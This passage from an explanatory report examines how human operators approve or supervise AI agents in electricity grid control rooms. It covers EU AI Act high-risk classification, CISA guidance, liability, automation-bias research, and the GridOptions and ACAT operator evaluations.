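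These duties apply to grid software only if it is high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that providers intend as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply, so whether the duties apply depends largely on the meaning of "safety component".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, treats a component as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. Software meant solely for performance optimisation, automation, user assistance or convenience has no safety function under the amendment's explanatory text. A congestion agent could be classified either way. A supplier might describe it as a way to use existing lines more cheaply, but a wrong switching action could cut off power to a hospital.

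The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interpret the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission published the draft before legislators adopted the amended definition. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, an AI system falls under the infrastructure entry only if the provider intends it as a safety component, it is used in running the listed infrastructure, and the organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another.

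The draft also takes a narrow view of safety functions. They include detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm, preventing or limiting that harm, and supervising another system that has a safety function. Tools that merely inform or optimise are outside. The European Commission gives these examples for electricity:

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
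| Camera, radar or drone surveillance of a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies in operating data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Detecting anomalies in operating data for the operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
| Warning the control room of an impending outage | No | Does not act, and is one safeguard among several |
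| Forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, though errors can affect stability |

The European Commission's two examples of anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. Both detectors examine operating data and report what they find to people, and an operator would want to check an anomaly precisely because it may affect grid stability. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to updating, and these two could benefit from an update.

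None of the Commission's electricity examples is an agent that switches lines. The closest comparison is in road traffic, where the Commission treats software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not an analytics tool that leaves changes to others. By analogy, an agent that switches lines unless an operator vetoes the action in time would probably be high-risk, while one that only recommends plans might not be. Moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight could therefore bring the software under Article 14.

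Requiring an operator's approval doesn't reliably keep a system outside the Act, though. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so human involvement does not rule out that classification. If a supplier sells a recommendation tool as protection against blackouts, the tool may qualify as high-risk even though an operator approves every plan.

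The Commission correctly points out that a false warning from a warning tool creates no outage, but a missed warning may matter more if operators have come to rely on the tool and no longer look for the problem themselves. If the draft's approach stands, the article that explicitly mentions automation bias will not cover some of the tools most likely to produce it.

### Which European dates apply now

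The AI Act and its 2026 amendment are both in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, but not every duty applies yet. The high-risk duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI built into certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

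A grid company using a high-risk agent in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 14 yet. It does have a duty under Article 4 to support the AI literacy of its staff, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amendment softened this duty, and companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A company could comply by giving an operator a short course, even if the operator learned little from it.

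A supplier that lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the December 2027 date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. McCann FitzGerald adds that public authorities using such systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The explanatory text does not settle whether retraining, which an agent may need as the grid's layout changes, counts as a significant change.

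### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on choosing between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices, such as a grid's SCADA system, that monitor and control physical equipment.

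The agencies advise companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop. They don't call for a ban, but they urge caution because problems can escalate before the operator notices. Where an AI system does change the control logic, they suggest points at which a person must step in, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. A grid agent might adjust voltage by itself within a narrow band, then wait for approval once a reading falls outside it. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they think "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

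They also want companies to compare false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose an agent checks the grid 1,000 times, and five of those checks involve a real problem. It catches all five but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 995 checks:

995 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false alarms.

The operator receives about 25 warnings, and only five are real. This gives the operator good reason to start dismissing the agent's warnings, even though its error rate appears low.

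Much of the remaining advice concerns what to do when the AI fails. Companies should decide in advance how poor its performance must get before they return to ordinary automation or manual control, and staff should keep the skills to work without it. CISA and its partners also recommend contracts that specify when AI features can be switched off and give the customer control over doing so. These measures address the ability to take over from the AI, which Article 14 largely leaves unspecified.

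### Who answers for an action nobody approved

Suppose the veto window for overload C closes at minute 14, the agent carries out a bad plan, and part of a city loses power. The operator had one minute to look at the plan. An engineer chose the length of the window months earlier, and a supplier built the agent.

Under the NERC standards, the grid company is responsible for any breach, even if software chose the action, because the duty to keep the network reliable remains with the company. These standards generally don't cover the supplier, as *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* points out, so a company that wants the supplier to share the cost has to arrange that by contract. In Europe, the TSO likewise remains responsible under the system operation guideline. Once the high-risk duties apply, a regulator could also ask whether the provider built in workable oversight and whether the TSO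 assigned it to someone with the necessary authority.

Neither set of rules makes the operator personally liable just for failing to veto an agent's action, although national employment, civil or criminal law might still apply to an individual. Blaming the operator would make little sense for overload C. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety, but that statement leaves open whether the responsible human is the operator, the engineer who set the window or the manager who approved the arrangement.

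Good records help to sort this out. The joint guidance recommends logging an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, the log might attribute the bad switching order to the operator. The company should also record who set the veto window and when, because that decision affected the outcome more than anything the operator did at minute 13.

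Records can show that an operator lacked control more reliably than they can show that the operator had it. If a careful review takes six minutes and the log shows approval after 20 seconds, the operator almost certainly didn't do one. But approval after six minutes doesn't prove a careful review, because the operator could have been on the phone. A certificate shows only that the operator once passed an examination, perhaps on a grid without an agent. To test whether operators can judge the agent's plans and take over from it, a company could include faulty plans in simulator sessions and count how many the operators reject, then switch the agent off and see whether they find a remedy in time.

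## What laboratory experiments show about people who approve or supervise automation

Researchers have long tested how people cope with faulty automation and sudden takeovers, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and simplified control tasks. Much of this work starts from an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that a designer may automate a process because people are unreliable, but still leaves people the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They typically have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes them worse at both.

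### Bainbridge's argument

Taking over from automation requires skills and knowledge that fade without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will probably have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

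An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation at once has no time for this. The National Research Council's estimate for dealing with a new situation on the grid happens to cover the same range.

Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when monitoring a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

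The argument also applies to approval. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions by remaking them in real time, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Grid operators are somewhat better off because they can run an agent's plan through contingency analysis, and testing one plan is much easier than finding the best of thousands. But this check won't reveal an error in the grid data if the agent and the contingency analysis use the same data.

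Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, though it draws on earlier studies. It predicts that people will take over a task less well after watching automation do it than after doing it themselves, and that the difference will be larger when the automation does more.

### Taking over after a failure

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, which is software that applies rules like those a specialist would use. Participants kept different amounts of control over the decisions. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris connect the out-of-the-loop problem with a shift from actively working out the situation to passively receiving information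 about it.

Participants had no second task, so competing work can't explain why they lost track. More automation also didn't consistently make the job feel easier. But the participants were students doing a fairly simple task, so their delays are weak evidence of how long a trained operator would need to understand an unfamiliar overload.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared many ways of dividing work between a person and a computer in a control task where the situation kept changing while the person decided. With more automation, participants tended to have better situation awareness but also reported more workload. Their performance after a failure had almost no overall relation to how much the computer had been doing.

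### What 18 experiments show together

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. Psychologists call this expected pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when software takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more within one stage.

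Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment has low, medium and high automation, which gives three pairs to compare. If performance improves with automation in two pairs and gets worse in one, then

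tau = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ +0.33.

If performance improved in all three pairs, tau would be +1. The averages across the experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people take over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

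The benefit in routine work is the clearest result. The decline after takeover is weaker but still statistically significant, and the loss of situation awareness only just reaches significance. Of the eleven experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

Rankings also omit the size of an effect, so a takeover delay of one second counts as much as a delay of one minute if both are statistically significant. The researchers treated non-significant differences as ties, so an experiment could show no effect only because it had too few participants. The table therefore shows the direction of the evidence, but a grid company can't use it to estimate how many minutes its operators would lose.

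The finding most relevant to AI agents comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses actions. Automation that chose actions was associated with better routine performance (average tau +0.68) but worse performance after people took over (average tau −0.90). The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, which helps them when the automation fails. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after takeover, so there is very little evidence for the −0.90 figure.

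Contingency analysis only provides information. An agent that proposes a switching plan takes that step beyond information, even if the operator must approve every plan, because the operator no longer has to come up with a remedy. Requiring approval therefore doesn't remove the cause that the meta-analysis proposes. Letting the operator direct the search for a remedy, as in Koster and colleagues' designs for TenneT, might preserve more of the operator's own thinking.

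The meta-analysis also found no safe intermediate level of automation. Each increase seemed to help with routine work but bring some risk when people had to take over. A 2021 presentation on the National Academies website likewise says that lowering the degree of automation reduces both the harm from a failure and the benefits when nothing fails.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in most of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simple tasks would hold for professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies from nuclear control room simulators, most of them from a research laboratory in Halden, Norway.

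One of these studies, from 2009, came close to human-on-the-loop oversight. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the operators, who had never worked with automation in control of a whole plant, stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected drop in performance did not occur, though the study was exploratory and had several other purposes.

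Another study tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, based on how often automatic devices acted, for how long, and how often operators replaced them. Depending on the formula, the researchers could justify almost any ranking. A grid company can't easily apply a finding about "high automation" if nobody can say which parts of a shift are highly automated.

The other two studies were controlled experiments with software that guides operators through procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. This experiment is weak evidence about trained crews because its participants worked alone and may have been mostly engineers. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them that way in one place but as licensed operators in another.

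The second study is the strongest evidence against the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), eight licensed crews used the procedure software in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's systems and control room in detail. Each crew worked with four versions, from manual to highly automated.

The crews spent about half an hour testing valves in the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to close a second valve to block the flow. The stuck valve mattered again when a new disturbance put the plant under stress, and again when the reactor then shut down automatically. This is much closer to control room work than a navigation exercise is, because the problem developed over time and operators had to deal with other events alongside it.

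Crews' response times, task performance and workload did not differ significantly with the level of automation, and their situation awareness improved as automation increased. These results do not fit the lumberjack effect, under which crews with more automation should have handled the failure less well.

### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working. A tool that helps crews manage faults may well help them manage a stuck valve, but this doesn't show what they would do if the tool gave a wrong instruction or became unavailable.

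It would be a mistake to dismiss the experiment for this reason, because equipment failures also occur while automation is running.

The nuclear result is encouraging for cases where equipment fails but the agent works correctly, such as when a circuit breaker jams halfway through the agent's switching sequence. It is much less informative about a faulty agent.

The second objection concerns how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. On the Seattle–Renton lines, this would be like knowing that the load on line 2 matters but not that it has reached 70%. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure as suited to this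 kind of work, where stopping the simulation to question operators would be disruptive. Even so, the measure captures only part of what an operator needs to know at takeover.

But the operators also reported poorer cooperation with the more automated versions and more out-of-the-loop difficulties. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could produce the same complaints. A company whose experienced operators made these complaints about a new agent would have good reason to investigate, even though the ratings don't prove that performance suffered.

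With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this by adding data from two more scenarios. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but it found none on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect in this setting less likely, though a small one is still possible.

Finally, the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether automation trades better performance in normal work for worse performance after a failure. That omission doesn't explain why the predicted harm didn't appear.

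The 2014 meta-analysis cites Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with commercial pilots as an example of automation that improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed. The nuclear studies show that this effect doesn't always occur among trained people, but the pilots' results suggest that training doesn't reliably prevent it.

### Approving advice that may be wrong

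Most takeover experiments examine what happens after automation stops. An operator at an approval gate instead deals with an agent that is still running and may be wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compares the two kinds of oversight more directly than most studies. Pilots performed a simulated weapons task manually, with partial automation and with full automation. In the partial version, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this version than under full automation, which suggests that making the final decision kept them more engaged. The result does not show how often they would have refused a wrongly identified target.

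Rejecting an automated system's advice is harder than it sounds. *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, notes that many workplaces introduced such aids explicitly to reduce human error. The aids can also cause errors through automation bias. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't alert them, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. In a grid control room, an operator might make an error of omission when an agent overlooks an overload, or an error of commission by approving a harmful switching plan that the agent proposed.

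Even experienced professionals may do worse with unreliable automation than with none. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 air traffic controllers used software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the software was reliable, they did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The unreliable condition always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

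Operators' stated trust in an agent is a poor guide to how they use it. A presentation on the National Academies website distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour, and reports that the two are often only weakly related. People may ignore a tool they trust because they enjoy doing the task themselves, or rely on one they distrust because they are busy or their employer requires it. An operator dealing with three overloads could approve plans from an agent they would criticise in a survey.

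More recently, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raised a similar concern about AI advice in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* They argue that tools meant to support human decisions often automate them unintentionally. If the AI does the analysis, the person becomes a passive supervisor and may reflect and learn less. This argument is consistent with the meta-analysis's explanation, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

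Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) write that in nuclear plants with computer-based procedures, automation may reduce workload, but operators may lose situation awareness or trust the system too much or too little. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies of partly automated cars, whose drivers must supervise continuously, had inconsistent findings on workload and on how much drivers looked away from the road.

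### Deciding before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to have operators choose an action before seeing the agent's. They would then have to work out the situation for themselves, and a disagreement would give them a reason to look more closely. This idea follows from the finding that people seem to cope better with failures when they have been choosing actions themselves.

An experiment suggests that requiring operators to decide first could also worsen performance by adding to their workload. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer gave them extra work. A rule that makes operators decide first would deliberately create the same double work.

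The extra time may be acceptable when the operator reviews a plan the day before, but it is much harder to justify when there are three overloads and 20 minutes to respond. Experienced grid operators may be able to use a quicker version, because they tend to recall one promising remedy as soon as they recognise a problem. They could record that first idea in a few seconds, without a full study, and then compare it with the agent's plan. Whether this would catch more bad plans needs to be tested with operators.

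Another option is to make the agent's reasoning and activity easier to see. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested this approach in three full-scope nuclear simulator studies with licensed crews. The principle is that operators should be able to directly observe the automation's responsibilities, goals and effects. A grid agent might show which lines it expects to relieve and which switches it has already moved, giving the operator something more specific to check than a confidence score alone.

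### Twenty wrong actions in a thousand

A simple calculation shows how attention and judgement combine. Suppose an agent chooses 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. Let *a* be the share of actions that the operator examines in time, and *c* the share of wrong actions that the operator recognises and stops after examining them. The number of wrong actions that reach the grid is

20 × (1 − *a* × *c*).

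Under approval, *a* is 100% because each action waits until the operator examines it. Clicking "accept" without looking counts as a very poor examination. Under supervision with a veto window, some actions go ahead before the operator examines them. The rates below are illustrative assumptions, not experimental measurements.

| Arrangement | Examined in time | Wrong actions recognised when examined | Wrong actions that reach the grid |
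|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with careful review | 100% | 70% | 6 |
| Supervision with careful review | 60% | 70% | About 12 |
| Approval with hurried review | 100% | 40% | 12 |

If operators review actions equally carefully, approval lets through half as many wrong actions as supervision. But having to approve everything may make operators hurry, and the advantage disappears if they then recognise only 42% of wrong actions (60% × 70%). Below that, more wrong actions reach the grid than under supervision.

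Workload makes this a realistic concern. A thousand reviews take 100 hours at six minutes each, but only about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each. A company that adds an approval gate but has only enough staff for the shorter reviews may get what the third row of the table describes while believing it has what the first row describes.

Operators also reject correct actions by mistake. If they reject 5% of the 980 correct actions, they block 49 useful actions, while careful review stops 14 harmful ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile if a wrong action could cause a blackout and rejecting a correct one causes a delay of only a few minutes. It is harder to justify during a storm, when rejecting a correct action might mean that an overload isn't fixed in time.

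The formula's biggest weakness is that it treats every wrong action as equally easy to recognise. Operators may immediately spot a plan that disconnects the wrong substation and miss one based on a plausible but outdated forecast. If the mistakes they miss are also the most harmful, a high catch rate can make oversight seem safer than it is.

### From the laboratory to a shift team

Some of these findings should carry over to trained operators fairly well. Professionals also lose skills they don't practice, and an expert who hasn't been following the grid won't know its current state. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies less directly, because it concerns displays on which little happens, while a grid operator also answers calls, studies outages and deals with other alarms. This work may keep the operator alert, but it also takes attention away from the agent.

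The effect sizes measured in these experiments don't transfer to control rooms. Participants in a short experiment are usually using the software for the first time, and it often fails at random, so all they can learn is how frequently it goes wrong. Grid operators might learn that an agent struggles during storms or after a substation's layout changes, and check it more carefully then. Training could also help. Earlier research found that letting people experience failures during training affects how they use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training.

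People often miss the first failure of an automated system and detect later ones better. Many experiments include several failures in one session, but an agent that makes one serious mistake a year would give most operators no chance to improve through repeated exposure. Operators could therefore do much better on the tenth faulty plan of a simulator session than on the first faulty plan of a real shift.

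In a team, a second operator might notice what the first has missed, or assume that the first has already checked. Experiments on individuals can't show which is more common. The nuclear simulator studies are more useful here because they involved whole crews, but those crews worked with procedures for a single plant. Grid operators manage a network whose layout changes and whose problems may begin in a neighbouring company's area.

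Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about predicting performance in complex systems, so they prefer to build up design principles from observations of complex work. That seems too pessimistic if it means ignoring simple experiments, which can isolate a cause that would be hard to see in a busy control room. But it is a reasonable warning against applying an effect size measured in students to a shift team.

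The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. A grid company could compare approval screens or veto windows the same way, by trying many versions with novices, who are easier to recruit, and then testing the few promising ones with its own operators.

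## What studies with grid operators found

Few grid operators have taken part in published tests of AI tools. The main studies involve eight senior operators at TenneT, one engineer in an American laboratory and 15 Nordic operators who answered a questionnaire. The studies mostly examine whether people can use a tool, what they think of it and how much effort it takes. Whether operators notice when the tool is wrong also matters for judging human oversight, but no published study seems to be designed to test this.

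### How GridOptions works

GridOptions, the tool that TenneT's operators use to plan for congestion over the next 24 hours, searches for several good plans that differ from one another, whereas many optimisation programs search for one best answer. It scores each plan on several goals. According to Koster, a plan should keep loads low on the intact grid and after the loss of any one element, require switching at as few moments as possible, and avoid large changes to the grid's layout.

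These goals conflict, as in this invented example.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest load on any line after one failure | 97% | 84% |
| Substations to reconfigure | 1 | 3 |
| Moments at which someone has to switch | 1 | 4 |

Plan A is easy to carry out but leaves little margin if the wind picks up. Plan B leaves more margin but requires someone to coordinate work at three substations. The better choice depends on how far the operator trusts the forecast and how busy the evening will be, so the operator can't choose from the numbers alone.

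In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) classify GridOptions as "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against a range of options instead of recommending one to accept or reject. They argue that this uses the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool.

The operator first chooses which forecast to use. GridOptions then shows the expected loads under a default strategy, and the operator looks for congested hours and for the lines or transformers that would be overloaded. If a remedy is needed, the operator compares the alternative strategies and checks the loads under the most promising one. A drawing of the substation then shows the exact switching actions. The operator arranges the switching separately, for example by telephone, so the human is in the loop.

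The operator can choose one of GridOptions' plans or ignore them all, but can't tell it to leave one substation alone and search again. Koster and colleagues describe this as one-way assistance, and their proposed designs would let the operator steer the search.

Offering several plans also does not protect against a bad forecast. If the wind output forecast is too low, every plan on the screen has the same error.

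### The 2025 evaluation

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time, in the control room. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded each task as failed, completed with help or completed alone. Nobody failed a task. Four operators completed everything without difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and the other two needed help more often.

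In a second session, three of the eight used the tool freely for a few broader tasks and rated its usability and their workload. The researchers chose two who had done very well in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the ratings, and a third who had done less well, as a check.

| Measure | Average score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 90 | 8 |
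| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Match between actual and intended use | 100 | 3 |

The performance score is good evidence that these operators can navigate the program, but not that they can judge its plans, because none of the test cases contained poor advice. The tasks measured whether operators took the correct steps in the interface, so an operator who would carry out any plan on the screen could have scored 100. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with less ideal solutions.

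A workload score of zero, the lowest possible, suggests that the program is easy to use in a calm session, but it can't measure how demanding it is for an operator to supervise an AI tool during a storm. The researchers expect that a more stressful situation might produce different results.

The trust score combines several attitudes. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, felt neutral about relying on them, and were positive about their potential to help. A moderate score could be appropriate for people who must check a machine's work, but in laboratory research, stated trust has predicted actual reliance poorly.

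Anderson and colleagues raised doubts about whether American operators would compare a list of remedies, since they tend to recall one and test it. At TenneT, all three operators compared strategies much as the tool's designers expected. However, they were planning ahead and had been given tasks that called for the tool, so they might still rely on a single remembered remedy when they have only 15 minutes to clear an overload.

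In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switching actions a strategy required. This saves time when the plan is the one they remember, but if the software proposed a familiar plan with one switch changed, operators who skipped the drawing might miss the change.

Viebahn works at TenneT and also led the 2024 paper on GridOptions, so TenneT was evaluating its own tool. An outside test would be useful, although the researchers are open about what they left out.

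### What eight people can establish

Suppose that every operator has the same probability *p* of failing the test. The probability that eight operators all succeed is then (1 − *p*)⁸. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with eight successes, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

So even though nobody failed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 31%. The same calculation for other group sizes gives the following limits.

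| People tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

In TenneT's favour, the eight operators were the tool's entire user group, so a statement about how they performed that day has no sampling error. The 31% matters for predicting how newly trained operators at TenneT or staff at another TSO will perform.

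Carrying out a bad plan is the more important kind of failure, but the evaluation gives no upper limit on how often operators would do this, because none of them had the opportunity.

### An overload that the forecast missed

Koster's thesis describes ordinary work in a TenneT control room for the regional 110 and 150 kilovolt grid. Koster spent two half-shifts there, watching eight operators and talking with four of them. The group included both regular and senior operators. The operators compared the options from GridOptions, which was still at an early stage of development, with their own judgement.

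During one observed incident, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit. The senior operator decided to wait but began preparing a backup plan, then opened the forecast and found no sign of the problem. When the load reached 120%, alarms went off and the operator could no longer wait. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the contingency analysis software, but neither was good enough. Paying producers to change their output would take too long, and a forced shutdown was risky.

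The operator finally isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security. With that temporary fix in place, the operator arranged for two producers to reduce their output, then looked for the cause. One facility had declared that it would produce nothing but was producing 70 megawatts.

Koster's account of this incident does not mention GridOptions, which probably couldn't have helped much because it takes its data from the same forecasting software that showed no congestion. An agent allowed to act under a veto window would have had the same problem if it relied on that forecast. An agent that read live measurements might have found the isolation sooner, but someone would have had to decide beforehand whether it could give up N-1 security without asking.

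The operator met all the conditions for effective control in this case by doubting what a screen showed. Koster found that operators routinely checked forecasts against live data, market prices and the weather, partly because they are responsible for the decision. The forecasts updated only every one to three hours and didn't explain why a problem would occur. Checking them took a lot of time and mental effort, and under pressure some operators watched little besides the bar charts of line loads.

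These observations come from two half-shifts, with no recordings allowed, so they can't show how often operators catch a forecasting error. They do suggest a realistic fault to include in future tests.

### An early recommender and one engineer

The closest thing to a test with poor advice happened by accident. In 2022, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, evaluated ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), an experimental program that recommended remedies for problems found by contingency analysis. The software could handle only one test grid with a fixed layout, so it is now only of historical interest, but its user's response is still informative.

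In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) had one participant solve seven problems in a replica control room, with and without ACAT. He could test remedies in a simulator before applying them to a second simulation that stood in for the real grid. The researchers measured his speed, the changes he made, any remaining violations and his heart rate, and asked him about his trust and workload.

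*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes its participant as a power system research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several power companies and knew real-time operations. He was therefore an expert, but not an operator on shift.

ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, and the participant solved the problems without doing so. It also never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations, which operators commonly do. It identified places by number instead of by substation name, so he had to translate each recommendation. He reported that understanding its output took longer than carrying out his own solution, and he often didn't follow its advice.

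This result is mildly encouraging for human oversight, because an expert who was free to reject bad advice did so. But any trained person would have noticed that this advice was bad. He might have missed a plan that looked like normal practice but was based on one wrong measurement. With only one participant, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%.

He was slower with ACAT on four problems and faster on three. The tool's effect is hard to measure with a single person, because he saw each problem more than once and improved with practice. He solved one problem immediately from memory. Wenskovitch and colleagues identify two problems where practice can't explain the difference in completion times, and he was faster with ACAT on one and slower on the other.

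| | Loss of a transformer in the south | Loss of a transformer in the west |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first | Without ACAT | With ACAT |
| Time without ACAT | 7 min 48 s | 4 min 49 s |
| Time with ACAT | 15 min 18 s | 2 min 28 s |
| Score for changes made, without ACAT (lower is better) | 369 | 203 |
| Score for changes made, with ACAT | 182 | 370 |
| Score for remaining violations, without ACAT (lower is better) | 0 | 46 |
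| Score for remaining violations, with ACAT | 0 | 79 |

In the southern problem, he took about twice as long with ACAT but needed far less intervention to reach an equally safe state. Whether that is an improvement depends on the deadline. He took slightly longer than the 15 minutes that the experiment's manual allowed for the most serious voltage problems.

In the western problem, with ACAT available, the participant found a complete solution in the trial simulator. When he moved to the simulated real grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that helps control voltage), because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, but violations remained. A plan needs to be checked again after the operator changes it.

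In the hardest problem, the contingency analysis failed to produce a solution. The participant attempted the problem twice, once with only the manual and once with ACAT as well. He removed every violation with ACAT and nearly all of them without it. He still rated the written procedures as much more trustworthy than ACAT.

On five of the seven problems, his trust in ACAT averaged between about 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, while his trust in the procedures was 3.0 or higher. Wenskovitch and colleagues doubt that better explanations alone would close this gap, and think the recommendations themselves had to improve. They planned a larger study with several engineers.

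### What Nordic operators expect

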